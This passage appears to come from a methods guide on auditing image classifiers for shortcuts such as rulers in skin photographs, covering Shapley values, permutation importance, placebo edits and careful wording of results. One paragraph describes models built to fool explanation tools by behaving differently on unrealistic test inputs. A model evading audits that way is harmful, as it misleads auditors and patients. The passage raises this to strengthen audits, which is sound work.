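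The second cue may be one that nobody has listed. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. A standard explanation method attributed none of the new network's predictions to sex, although the new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Other inputs presumably carried much of the same information. Similarly, a skin classifier trained to ignore rulers could still make mostly the same predictions if the clinic that uses rulers also has a distinctive camera.

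*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in a detector of AI-generated pictures. The real photographs had all passed through one online service and the generated ones came from another, so the detector could tell them apart by traces of how each file had been processed. Removing one trace led the detector to rely on another.

The same study shows how a score near its limit can hide reliance. One version of the detector called 96 of 100 edited frames real. None of the heatmap methods, which mark the parts of a picture that matter to the model, beat the best trivial control on that version, but most did on another. The difference came from the detector, because the first version's output hardly changed. The adjusted gap for rulers shrinks for the same reason when a mole's clean score is already high.

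Finally, the pasted ruler may not look enough like a real one, for example because it has no shadow or comes from another manufacturer. An auditor can check for this with the planted model if that model was trained on photographs of real rulers. If the planted model responds to real rulers but its adjusted gap for pasted ones is near zero, then a near-zero gap in the audited model does not show that it ignores real rulers.

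### The dispute over off-distribution inputs

Researchers disagree about whether a model's response to an unrealistic input is worth measuring. Much of the debate concerns *Shapley values* for models that use tables of data. These values divide a prediction among the model's inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. The model still needs a value for every input that has not yet been added, and the dispute is over how to choose those values.

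Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the values used to replace an input should come from the data as a whole, even if this creates combinations of inputs that never occur. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so changing an input and observing the output is a legitimate experiment on the model.

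Their example is a model that returns its first input and ignores the second. Both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal in the data. Suppose both are 1. If the researcher fills in a missing input only with values that are realistic given the known one, knowing the second input reveals the first, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Adding the second input after the first changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the second input a credit of (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25, although the model never uses it. If the researcher instead draws the missing value without regard to the known input, the second input gets zero credit.

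One objection to this kind of experiment is that models behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) raise it in *Please Stop Permuting Features* against permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a table and measures how much the model's error grows. (This is not the Hooker who developed ROAR.) Shuffling a pregnancy column, for example, would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

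In a simulation with ten inputs, five mattered equally, and two of those five were strongly correlated. In random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a 20% larger true effect. It ranked the inputs correctly in linear models, which extrapolate in a straight line. In another simulation, 100 neural networks trained on similar data disagreed more with each other the further an input lay from the training data. This fits Hase and colleagues' point about text classifiers and their random starting weights.

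Frye and colleagues make the same objection to Shapley values, which they say have a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" when the inputs are unrealistic. They trained a model to detect outliers whose first five features contradicted the other 15, so a correct explanation would rank those five highest. Explanations that used unrealistic inputs failed to do so in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Explanations that used realistic inputs failed far less often.

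Each side's remedy has a drawback. Realistic inputs can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as in the example with two equal inputs. Hooker and Mentch recommend either replacing values only with plausible ones or training a new model without the feature. Retraining changes the question, as it does in ROAR. Both remedies made correlated inputs look less important, because each input could substitute for the other.

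### Two questions behind the dispute

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on what the researcher wants to know. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what would change the bank's decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loan records and changed each applicant's most important features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they chose the features with the method that allows unrealistic inputs, because that method assigns importance only to features the model uses.

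A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares more about the disease than about any particular model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the method that uses realistic inputs found more of those 40. This method spreads credit over correlated genes, including genes that the model ignores. In a model of mortality, it gave credit to body mass index because the index correlates with waist size and other inputs, even though Chen and colleagues had left the index out of the model.

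Suppose a classifier responds only to ink, which raises its score, and rulers usually appear in the same photographs as ink. Pasting in a ruler doesn't change the score, so a clinic can correctly conclude that putting rulers away won't affect its scores. Photographs with rulers still get higher scores on average, which matters to someone comparing clinics and can be shown with unedited photographs alone.

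Chen and colleagues' distinction does not settle whether a classifier would respond to a real ruler as it does to a pasted one. The objection about extrapolation is weaker here than for tables, where changing one value can create a record of a pregnant man, because a ruler beside a mole is common. But the classifier has probably never seen the hard edges and wrong lighting of a pasted ruler. A placebo can subtract the usual effect of these flaws, but only a photograph of a real ruler removes them.

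### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a "source of controversy". Aghilar and colleagues defend interventions, arguing that unrealistic inputs are part of what their method is meant to measure, not an error in it. They also accept that the values used to replace a missing feature define the quantity being measured. For an image test, this means that a gap can be interpreted only relative to its placebo, so the researcher has to report both.

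Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling inputs without restrictions is flawed because it can produce impossible combinations, such as a child who is retired. One of their remedies predicts each input from the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution if a particular statistical model describes how the inputs depend on each other. That assumption may be reasonable for a table with ten columns, but it seems unlikely to hold for the pixels of a photograph.

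*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation" and recommends generating realistic replacements. It notes that this requires a second model, whose validity somebody also has to check. In image tests, that model is the image editor, and sham edits are part of the check.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They study experiments that change a network's internal values instead of its input, and conclude that unrealistic values can be harmless or misleading depending on the claim. In one example, a small network with three hidden units assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. Real examples of A activate only the first or second unit, and examples of class B activate none. Adding the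 average difference between the classes to the B examples makes the network classify both as A, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference. But for one of them, the total comes entirely from the third unit, which no real example activates.

A pasted ruler could likewise raise the melanoma score through a part of the network that real rulers never activate. The score would then change even though the classifier does not use rulers in ordinary photographs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. This is a reason to test the method on models with planted shortcuts, where the researcher knows at least part of the answer.

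A dishonest developer can also exploit unrealistic inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines models built to mislead explanation tools by relying on a protected attribute for ordinary data but behaving differently on unrealistic inputs. Two measures that judge explanations by changing inputs and recording the change in prediction failed to identify the correct explanation, one in three of ten cases and the other in seven. A vendor could similarly train a skin classifier to give low scores whenever it detects a pasted object. The classifier would then pass a test that pastes rulers into images while still responding to real rulers.

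Being easy to understand doesn't make a method reliable either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version of Shapley values that analysts rated clearest treats all missing inputs as independent, which makes unrealistic combinations more common.

### How to word a finding

Suppose the scores of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.38 come from 170 harmless moles, each from a different patient, and the confidence interval for the adjusted gap is 0.04 to 0.10. The evidence supports this wording:

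Pasting a ruler beside 170 harmless moles raised the classifier's average melanoma score from 0.20 to 0.38. A blank strip of the same size in the same place raised it to 0.31. The ruler therefore raised the score by 0.07 more than the strip did (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.10). The test did not include real rulers, and the training data were not available.

This wording overstates it:

"The classifier has learned from biased data that rulers mean melanoma. This shortcut adds 0.18 to its scores and causes it to misdiagnose patients."

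A blank strip produces 0.11 of the 0.18 gap. Nobody has examined the training data, so the bias is a guess, and the remaining 0.07 could come from tick marks that look like streaks. Testing the claim about patients would require real photographs with known diagnoses. If the clinic flags only scores above 0.50, most of these moles may still be on the correct side of the threshold.

A negative result also needs careful wording. If the ruler had raised the score to 0.32 instead of 0.38, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.04 for the adjusted gap, the researcher could report that the test found no additional effect of a pasted ruler and that effects above about 0.04 are unlikely under these conditions. The result would not show that the classifier ignores rulers, because it might respond to real rulers, or to rulers only when they appear with ink.
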